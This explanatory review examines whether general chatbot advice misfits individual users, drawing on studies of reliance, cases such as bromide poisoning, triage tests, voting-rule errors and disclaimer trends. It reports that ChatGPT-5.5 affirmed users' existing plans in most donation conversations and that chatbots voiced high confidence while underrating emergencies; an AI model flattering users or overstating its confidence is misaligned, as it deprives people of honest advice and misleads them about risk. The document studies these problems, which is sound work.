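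Making chatbots less cautious in general would not solve the problem, because the same chatbot can be too cautious with some users and not cautious enough with others. ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of routine cases, but in 51.6% of emergencies it recommended slower care than the patient needed. A chatbot that told nearly everyone to see a doctor soon would send people with minor complaints to appointments they did not need and delay care for people with emergencies.

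## Do people act on chatbot advice?

Advice that does not fit a person usually harms them only if they act on it. Many people say they follow what chatbots tell them, but studies comparing people who received AI advice with people who did not have sometimes found no detectable difference between the two groups.

### Trust, intention and action

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's answer about intermittent fasting influenced the person who asked. The researcher could ask whether the person trusts the chatbot, intends to fast, or, two weeks later, has fasted. Any of these answers can mislead, because people sometimes ignore advisers they trust, abandon plans they meant to keep, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Even if the person did fast, they may have decided to before asking the chatbot. To find out whether the advice made a difference, the researcher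 must compare people who received it with similar people who did not.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites research showing that people may accept advice from a system they have reservations about. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. Both points fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that lower trust need not mean less influence.

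Measures of action can mislead too. Studies like those reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) count over-reliance only when people accept incorrect advice. If a researcher marked a fasting plan "correct", a person on insulin who followed it would count as relying on the chatbot appropriately.

### What people reported doing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, led a study of whether people say they act on chatbot advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

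Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. People who had said on the day that they intended to follow it were much more likely to report doing so. The share stayed above 60% even for advice that a language model rated as hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have large consequences. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, but education made no clear difference.

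The control group received chatbot suggestions about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them also said they had followed the advice. The 16-point gap therefore compares personal advice with hobby tips, and no group went without advice. If half of the participants would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, the advice would have changed the behaviour of only about a quarter of participants. People may also have remembered following the advice more closely than they did, or said yes after trying one suggestion out of several.

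People who found the advice surprising were somewhat more likely to report following it, which suggests that participants were not just carrying out plans they already had. Participants in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues found surprising advice less credible, but they were judging advice given to a fictional patient. Someone with a problem of their own may value a suggestion they had not considered.

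Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed hobby tips. Perhaps people who were ready to make a change were more likely both to act and to feel better.

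An average could hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted the participants whose depression or anxiety symptoms had clearly worsened. The share was about 6–8% in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies.

These results provide little evidence about advice that does not fit the person receiving it. The researchers had a second model block replies it considered harmful. They reviewed the blocked replies and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. But the experts whose ratings trained the blocking model had judged replies by how far they departed from accepted best practice, so a reply that followed best practice could have passed even if it was wrong for the participant. The study also did not recruit people who were ill, who would be more likely to need an exception to general health advice.

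### A decision about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. About 423 of the 572 people in the final sample made the decision, and the rest acted as advisers.

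The table shows each group's average donation with its 95% confidence interval (the range of averages consistent with the data), and the average trust rating for each type of adviser.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9–29.7 | 5.64 |
| Human | £28.3 | £24.5–32.2 | 4.35 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2–34.5 | – |

People trusted the AI far more than the human advisers and found its advice more convincing, but average donations did not differ significantly. People with an AI adviser also said its advice changed their minds more, but this difference was small and did not hold up in every analysis.

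The result does not rule out an effect from AI advice. The reported statistics are consistent with effects ranging from a £10 drop in the average donation to a rise of about £1. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate, and it was weakest when comparing the AI with no adviser.

The AI also rarely argued for a different decision. It affirmed what the person was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to.

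People with an adviser had to state a provisional amount before the conversation, and that amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. Some may have wanted to stay consistent with the figure they had named. Real users often start a conversation with a plan, but those without one may be easier to influence.

### Two groups with opposite advice

Giving similar people conflicting advice and seeing whether their choices diverge is a better test of how far people follow a chatbot than studying one that agrees with everyone. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI, and could then revise their choice.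 The models that produced the portfolios had data on the products but none on the participants.

The researchers measured where each final portfolio lay between the two recommendations:

a = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here p is the participant's portfolio, A is the aggressive recommendation and C is the conservative one, each written as a list of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding the results. The denominator is the squared distance between the two recommendations. A portfolio scores 0 if it matches the conservative recommendation exactly and 1 if it matches the aggressive one exactly.

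The two groups' average scores would have been about the same if the advice had no influence, and would have differed by 1 if everyone had copied it. They differed by 0.37, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's choices. For example, the aggressive portfolio held 40 percentage points more in high-risk products than the conservative one, and people who saw the aggressive portfolio held about 14 points more than people who saw the conservative one.

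Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and those who did moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's recommendation. Some resisted because they were overconfident in their own choices. After the task, 27% thought their original portfolio had offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%.

A short explanation of the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference. Poor reasons may matter more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. Rejecting badly justified advice would not help much against general answers, which often come with good reasons that don't apply to the reader.

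The experiment probably made the advice easier to follow than in daily life, because the recommended percentages appeared next to the participant's own. The pension was also hypothetical, although participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) based on their portfolio's simulated performance.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants privately rolled a die, reported the result, and could earn more by lying. Some first read advice from a person or an AI that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, while others read none. According to Maier and colleagues, the published version found that advice to be dishonest increased lying whether it came from a person or an AI.

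### Handing over decisions

Experiments like these can't show how often people leave personal decisions to a chatbot in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and other institutions, used language models to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

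Some users let the chatbot make one decision after another. They asked what to text a partner, sent the chatbot's wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message. Others asked it to plan medical treatment or manage their finances. Some users said they regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted. Some wrote "It wasn't me," and others wished they had trusted their own intuition. Some of these messages led to arguments or rejection.

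The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. In another 0.048%, users had adopted a false belief and often seemed to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Such cases were rarer in technical conversations than in personal ones. There was at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

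These rates are not comparable with the 75.6% in the UK study. Luettgau and colleagues counted everyone who said they had followed advice, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted only cases that had gone wrong and had left evidence in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not appear in the figures, so Sharma and colleagues consider them a lower bound. However, the model that classified the conversations may have made mistakes. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

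Regret is also an unreliable sign of harm. Most users who acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. A person who follows advice that doesn't fit their situation may be just as satisfied, especially if they never notice the loss, such as tax relief they didn't claim.

Many of the regretted messages were also written for a particular situation rather than as general answers. The study still shows that some people act on a chatbot's words almost immediately, without considering whether the words suit them.

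### Why the findings differ

The findings on reported action and donations are compatible because people can follow advice that doesn't change what they do. If a chatbot told every user to do what they already intended, nearly all of them could truthfully say they had followed its advice, yet they would act no differently from people who received none. ChatGPT-5.5 came close to doing this in the donation experiment. In the pension and die-rolling experiments, the advice did not depend on people's first choice, and their behaviour changed.

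The type of decision probably matters too. People can decide how generous to be without an expert, but many are unsure how to invest a pension or deal with a health problem. People have more reason to change their minds when an adviser seems to know something they do not.

The role of stakes is less clear. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear decline in how readily people followed a chatbot's advice as the stakes rose. The donation decision had real consequences only for a participant who won the lottery, so it is a weak test of how people behave when a mistake would be expensive.

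Averages can also hide effects on individuals, as in the Kenyan experiment on business advice. If an adviser encouraged generous people to give more and selfish people to give less, the average donation might not change. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* reports that the average Kenyan owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Two owners could therefore both follow the advice and do quite different things. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes one successful car-wash owner who began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

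Advice can fail people even when it doesn't change what they do. Suppose a person on insulin has already decided to fast, asks a chatbot about it and receives an encouraging general plan. A comparison with people who received no advice would find no effect, because this person would have fasted anyway. But a good adviser would have asked about medicines and might have persuaded the person not to fast. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users would miss many such chances to prevent harm, even if it rarely persuaded anyone to do something new.

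### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people sound general advice that was known not to fit them and recorded what they did. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with their own assessment, which left them and the people they were cooperating with worse off. Their disagreement with the advice gave them some warning, but advice that does not fit may seem reasonable. The pension experiment gave the same portfolios to people of 35 and 55, who may need different levels of risk, but the main analysis did not examine whether people were less likely to follow a portfolio that suited them badly.

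A direct test would need four groups. Half of the participants would be people the advice suits and half people it does not, and the researchers would give the advice to a random half of each. Let F be the rise in the share who take the recommended action, in percentage points, among people the advice suits, and M the rise among people it does not. The share of the advice's influence that users filter out for themselves is then

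1 − M / F.

Suppose 20% of people would take the action without advice, whether or not it suits them. With advice, the share rises to 60% among those it suits and 50% among those it does not. The advice therefore adds 40 points in the first group (F) and 30 in the second (M), so its effect on people it does not suit is three-quarters as large as its effect on those it suits. If M were close to zero, the sceptics would be right that users can tell when general advice does not apply to them. The experiment would need about 2,500 people, only slightly more than Luettgau and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference between F and M.

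Researchers could not ethically give a fasting plan to people on insulin, but they could run a study with small sums of money. For example, a chatbot might recommend a savings account that pays more interest but charges a penalty for early withdrawal. The account would suit most participants, but not those who had said in a survey weeks earlier that they would soon need the money. The researchers should not ask about this again just before the advice, since that would remind people of what they might otherwise overlook. Afterwards, they could refund any losses and ask people who had chosen badly whether they had known about the penalty. A reminder might be enough to help those who had.

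## What harm has misapplied advice done?

The best-documented injury from chatbot advice involved a salt substitute that would be unsafe for anyone, so it was not a simple case of good advice reaching the wrong person. The clearest examples of advice that didn't suit the person asking come from tests in which nobody followed it. Good evidence shows that chatbots give answers that could hurt some users, but there is much less evidence of how often this has happened.

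### Bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. After he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors diagnosed bromism, or poisoning by bromide, which was once a common ingredient in sedatives. His blood bromide level was more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay.

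For three months, the man had replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide bought online. He had read about the harms of salt, found only advice on cutting sodium, and decided to try cutting out chloride. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors think that answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning.

The doctors who reported the bromide poisoning never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The chatbot noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

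If the man received a similar answer, he overgeneralised by applying to food a claim that holds only for other uses. The missing fact was the purpose of his question rather than anything about his health, so this was not a misfit in the usual sense. If he had asked about food and ChatGPT still suggested bromide, the answer was wrong. Only the conversation log could show which happened.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. The man had studied nutrition at college, planned the experiment himself, and was already on an extremely restrictive diet. But without the chatbot he might never have thought of bromide. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

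The case probably became known because it was unusual. Bromism is rare, and the man's strange blood results led his doctors to consult poison specialists. Even so, he at first reported taking no medicines or supplements, and he explained the bromide only as he recovered. If a person on insulin collapsed after following a fasting plan, it would look like ordinary low blood sugar, and the staff might never ask where the plan came from. Published cases therefore tend to overrepresent bizarre mistakes and may miss most harm from advice that is sound for other people.

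### Google's health summaries

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that one wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, according to Search Engine Journal. Eating less fat is common advice for the general public, and the summary may have extended it to people who need the opposite. But the summary was explicitly about people with pancreatic cancer, so it was an error whatever the cause. Another summary listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*. This was wrong for every reader, because pap tests screen for cervical cancer.

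The summaries about liver tests were closer to a case of advice that is right for some people and wrong for others. According to The Guardian's *Google Ditches Some AI Health Summaries After Experts Alarm*, a search for the normal range produced many numbers with little context and no allowance for sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. Suppose the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 33 for men and 25 for women, and a summary gives only 33. A woman with a result of 30 could wrongly conclude that it was normal. Checking the number might not reveal the mistake, because 33 is the correct limit for men.

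The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, feared that Google's search summaries would lead people with serious liver disease to think their test results were normal and skip follow-up appointments. Many have no symptoms until the disease is advanced, so they would have little else to warn them. The charity also said that the normal ranges Google gave could differ drastically from the accepted ones, which suggests that some were wrong for everyone. Google changed its summaries for these searches, but the charity warned that rewording the question could still produce a misleading summary.

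Google disputed the Guardian's reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of its summaries were factual and helpful. The charity described a danger to patients but did not identify anyone who had missed an appointment.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely quoted figure on harmful health advice comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test, for which the hospital system's researchers wrote 60 medical cases and three doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. In 52% of its answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended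 less urgent care than the doctors had.

That result covers only two kinds of emergency: asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced it to 64 answers about four cases, two of each kind. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of those answers, including 28 of the 32 about asthma but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. A doctor who reviewed answers for the paper did not agree that the asthma cases required immediate emergency care.

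The original test also made ChatGPT Health rate urgency by choosing one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models and varied the format. The table shows how often the models' answers counted as not urgent enough.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the original test | 17% |
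| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 21% |

Every answer behind the 50% figure advised the patient to see someone the same day, which counted as too slow, but none told the patient to stay at home. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a check, such as a blood sugar reading, gave a bad result. Whether that is safe depends on the patient having a meter and using it, which a test that stops after one reply cannot show. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that the original result was wrong for that product. But a figure based on four cases and this sensitive to format is a poor estimate of how chatbots handle emergencies in general.

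In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. If the original doctors were right about the urgency, this advice did not fit the case, although seeing a doctor in a day or two is reasonable for many people with asthma symptoms. The question included the decisive facts, as in the tests by In and colleagues, so missing information does not explain the mismatch.

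Mount Sinai's researchers also found that alerts directing users to a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases. They underestimated an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time. They did the same in about 96% of all their answers, so a user could not have relied on reported confidence to spot the mistakes.

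All these patients were fictional. Real conversations show what people ask, but usually not what happened to them afterwards. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations by Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University. Agrawal worries about answers that are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context. When one user asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home, the chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. Other people ask for the dose of a drug for an illness they may not have, and a dose that is correct for that illness may still harm them. Neither this work nor the risk ratings of donated ChatGPT conversations recorded whether anyone was injured.

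### Money

The size of an error is easier to calculate in financial tests. In the Indian fund example, a non-resident given the figure for residents would expect Rs. 16,485 too much, or about 3% of the true proceeds. The fund would withhold the tax either way, so any loss would come from acting on the wrong figure, perhaps by selling an investment worth keeping or promising the money to someone else.

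The delivery driver with credit card debt had more to lose relative to his income, but he was fictional and might have ignored the advice.

The business experiment in Kenya provides stronger evidence of real losses because the researchers measured the results of real business owners. Struggling owners did worse with the AI assistant than with printed guides. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so owners' decisions to seek AI advice cannot explain the difference.

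None of these owners could have known that the assistant had cost them money. Even an owner whose income fell after a price cut could not tell how the business would have done with the printed guide. Losses like this are unlikely to appear in complaints or surveys.

### Voting rules

US election rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, so a rule that is correct in one place can keep someone from voting in another. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in early 2024 in which a chatbot wrongly implied that people with felony convictions in Nevada must go through a process to regain the vote, as they must in some other states. In the same test, four of five chatbots told Nevada voters that registration closed weeks before election day, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. That is true in many states,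 but Nevada allows people to register on election day. The chatbots may have repeated rules from other states, though the wrong answers alone aren't enough to confirm this.

General advice can be accurate and still leave someone unable to vote in a primary. For KSL's *AI bots, ballots and the best sources for reliable election information*, reporters asked chatbots how to vote in Utah's primary. ChatGPT recommended registering, choosing a party "if necessary", finding a polling place and voting. An expert judged this general but accurate. However, only registered Republicans could vote in Utah's Republican primary, and the deadline for switching from another party had passed in January, so the advice failed for a Democrat who wanted to switch.

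The right answer can also vary within a state. Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information* describes a test by New York's attorney general in which a chatbot's advice could have sent a New York City voter to the wrong early-voting site. The city assigns early-voting sites by address.

Newer models still make similar mistakes. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 12% of the answers were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. One recurring error was the claim that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this, and a neighbour who followed the advice there could face criminal penalties.

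Many of the other errors came from using an outdated rule, not another state's rule. In Arizona, for example, most models gave the deadline for fixing a signature problem as five business days after the election, when the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. Like citing the capital gains rule that India had replaced, this was a plain error, because it was wrong for every Arizona voter in that election.

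The models also tended to leave out exceptions when a question was broad. Utah asks people voting by mail to write four identification digits on their ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 answers did. A voter who had forgotten the digits would usually need to ask about the rule directly to learn that the ballot could still be counted.

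De la Fuente and colleagues treat the 12% as the share of answers that could seriously mislead voters. But by their definition, incomplete answers could also lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot, so the share that could make someone lose their vote may be higher. On the other hand, they chose several states because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

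States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google in early 2026, compared with an error rate of 7–8% a few months earlier. The later test covered fewer states and different questions, and many of the answers were still incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned an official state website in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. A chatbot cannot name the nearest polling place without knowing where the voter lives, but it can give answers to other questions that sound complete without knowing the facts that would change them.

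Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Its main figures came from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could mislead someone into missing a deadline or a required step. The error rate ranged from one in ten answers for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the test, but the nonprofit had compared the test answers with those on Claude's website and found them similar.

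Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a detailed summary of NPR's report, gives one example of a wrong voting rule, in which Claude listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Someone who trusted those dates could have missed the chance to register. There is no sign that the dates came from another state, so the error does not show that chatbots apply one state's rules in another.

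Scottish voters may have had a similar problem. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that chatbots got 34% of questions wrong before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election, and that some misstated the identification rules. Voters must show photo ID in UK general elections but not in Scottish Parliament elections, so the chatbots could have confused the two, though the report does not say so. None of these tests followed real voters to see whether anyone lost their chance to vote.

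### Surveys of reported harm

People have reported harm in surveys, but their answers are hard to interpret. The Canadian Medical Association commissioned a survey of 5,001 people in November 2025. Those who followed AI health advice were five times as likely to report a bad effect on their health as those who did not, according to CTV News. CTV describes these as effects people experienced "as a result" of following the advice. If the survey question was worded the same way, people who had not followed any AI advice could hardly have said yes, so a large gap was almost inevitable.

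If the question was about bad effects more generally, illness could explain much of the gap. Suppose 60% of people who follow AI advice have a long-term illness, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that 20% of ill people and 2% of healthy people report a bad effect, whether or not they followed AI advice. Then 12.8% of the followers and 3.8% of the others would report a bad effect, a ratio of more than three to one, even though the advice had harmed nobody.

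The ratio also doesn't measure how common harm is, since five times a very small share is still small. The participants were not a random sample of Canadians.

Company surveys are even weaker evidence. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That figure is hard to reconcile with Kemp's report that only one in five people who sought financial guidance used AI. If both figures applied to the whole population, nearly everyone who used AI for guidance would have lost money. Pearl.com may also benefit if people see chatbots as a poor substitute for professionals.

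Uswitch, a British price comparison service, found that 23% of AI users said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Embarrassment was the most common of the listed problems, at 30%, followed by financial losses at 25%. If those are percentages of the people who had a problem, about 6% of AI users lost money, less than a third of Pearl.com's figure.

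Uswitch asked about incorrect advice, so someone who followed accurate advice that did not suit them might have answered no. People may also blame a chatbot for a loss that would have happened anyway. Because surveys can both miss harm and overstate it, their figures are not a reliable minimum.

### What is known about frequency and severity

The bromide case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to an injury serious enough to keep someone in hospital for weeks, and the Kenyan experiment suggests that generic advice can reduce a business's income. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often either happens. In the fasting example, the number of injuries depends heavily on rates that nobody has measured. The plan was wrong for about 136,000 of the million people who asked. If the advice caused 30% of them to fast, as in the invented figures for the proposed experiment, about 41,000 people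 would fast because of it. About 400 of them would be seriously hurt if the injury rate were one in 100, and about 40 if it were one in 1,000.

Public lists of incidents cannot supply these rates. The AI Incident Database includes the bromide case, for example, but nobody knows how many people received a similar answer and ignored it. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring of what AI systems tell people about politics. Such monitoring would show how often the answers are wrong, but researchers would still need to find out which users acted on them and what happened next.

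A useful record of a case would include the full conversation, the relevant facts about the user (including any the chatbot did not have), what the user did, and the result. Emergency departments and poison centres could ask patients whether a chatbot influenced what they took or how long they waited, and ask permission to keep the conversation. Election offices could ask similar questions of people who missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place, as could tax advisers of clients who filed incorrectly. These records would show which kinds of mismatch between advice and user cause harm, but not how common they are among all users.

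To estimate the rate of serious harm, researchers would have to follow people from the time they received the advice, including those who came to no harm. More than 1,200 people donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, so some users might also agree to share medical records. The study would have to be large, because even if none of 3,000 people who acted on advice that did not fit them came to serious harm, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000.

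## Do disclaimers make users more careful?

Companies mostly try to make users careful with disclaimers, such as ChatGPT's on-screen notice that it can make mistakes. A disclaimer is cheap to add, but because it is shown without any knowledge of the user, it can't indicate whether an answer suits them. In experiments, general notices have usually changed people's behaviour little or not at all. Like the experiments on trust, these used advice that was simply wrong, so they are only indirect evidence about advice that doesn't suit the user.

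### From notice to action

According to earlier research summarised in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a warning works only if people notice it, understand it, see it as relevant to their own decision, and act on it. Some readers drop out at each step. For example, if 80% of readers noticed a disclaimer, 80% of those understood it, half of those thought it applied to them, and half of those acted on it, only 16% of all readers would change what they did.

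Suppose the line "This is not medical advice" appears under the fasting plan. A regular user has probably seen it under answers about headaches and vitamins, and may no longer notice it. Someone who does read it may assume it is there to protect the company legally, because it doesn't mention any danger in skipping meals.

People with unusual cases are most likely to fail at the third step. A healthy adult and a person on insulin see the same disclaimer. If the plan suits 86% of the people who ask, as in the earlier calculation, anyone who assumes the warning is meant for someone else will usually be right. The person on insulin has no reason to assume otherwise unless they already know that insulin makes fasting dangerous. In that case the disclaimer might remind them, but only weakly, because it does not mention insulin.

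A user who takes the warning seriously may still not know what to do. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes suggests checking the facts, but the facts in the fasting answer are correct.

A disclaimer could also reduce harm without helping anyone judge whether advice suits them. In the invented figures for the missing experiment, advice raised the share of people who acted by 40 percentage points among those it suited and by 30 among those it did not. If a disclaimer cut both effects by a fifth, to 32 and 24 points, fewer people would follow advice that was wrong for them, but fewer would also follow advice that was right for them. The effect would still be a quarter smaller among people the advice did not suit, as it was without the disclaimer. To help people judge fit, a disclaimer would have to reduce the effect by a larger proportion among those people than among people the advice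 suited.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Many chatbots used to put a disclaimer in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 did this. In early 2025 they asked the models 500 common medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

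The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, so an answer that told someone on insulin to speak to their doctor before fasting would have counted as having no disclaimer, although that advice would have helped far more than "I am an AI".

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell in OpenAI's later models, to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, but the decline was not steady across companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The researchers also used the models through developer interfaces, which leave out any notice that a website displays around the answer. ChatGPT still shows users such a notice on screen, while Grok, the chatbot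 on X, has one only in its terms of service, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

Disclaimers were rarest in answers about the safety of medicines and how they interact. Across all the models, they appeared in only 2.5% of these answers, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health. Yet a single fact about the user can matter most when the question is about medicines, because whether a drug is safe often depends on what else the person takes.

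Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret medical images, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is doubtful, because their rates for the four models from 2025 average about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays. Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Disclaimers can still be useful when a model is more accurate, because it can give an unusual user advice that suits most people but not that user.

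### Advice to see a doctor

Chatbots that no longer say they are not doctors may still send people to one. In a study published in March 2026, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 questions that real patients had sent to doctors online. A physician and a psychologist rated the urgency of each question. GPT-4o then placed each answer on a five-step scale:

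1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a professional if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a professional
5. advice to do so urgently

If an answer contained several of these, only the highest counted.

Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued. This is consistent with the earlier study. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers by the strict definition of Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its answers to the patients' questions reached one of the top two steps. The questions also differed. One set came from common searches and the other from people describing their own undiagnosed symptoms, where mentioning a doctor is more appropriate.

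All four models in the study gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. Of the 160 answers to highly urgent questions, 156 told the patient to see a professional without waiting for symptoms to get worse. But at least 57% of the answers to the least urgent questions did so too, even though the raters thought online advice was enough at first.

A referral is more useful than a disclaimer in that it tells people what to do. But if most people receive one, it gives little sign that a particular user is at unusual risk. The models adjusted their advice to how urgent the symptoms were, but someone on insulin who asks about fasting may have no symptoms to report. Reis and colleagues also excluded patients already diagnosed or treated for their complaint, and did not check whether the advice was accurate or whether anyone would have followed it.

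Disclaimers do not seem to mark the riskiest answers either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the paper reports almost no correlation between how often answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

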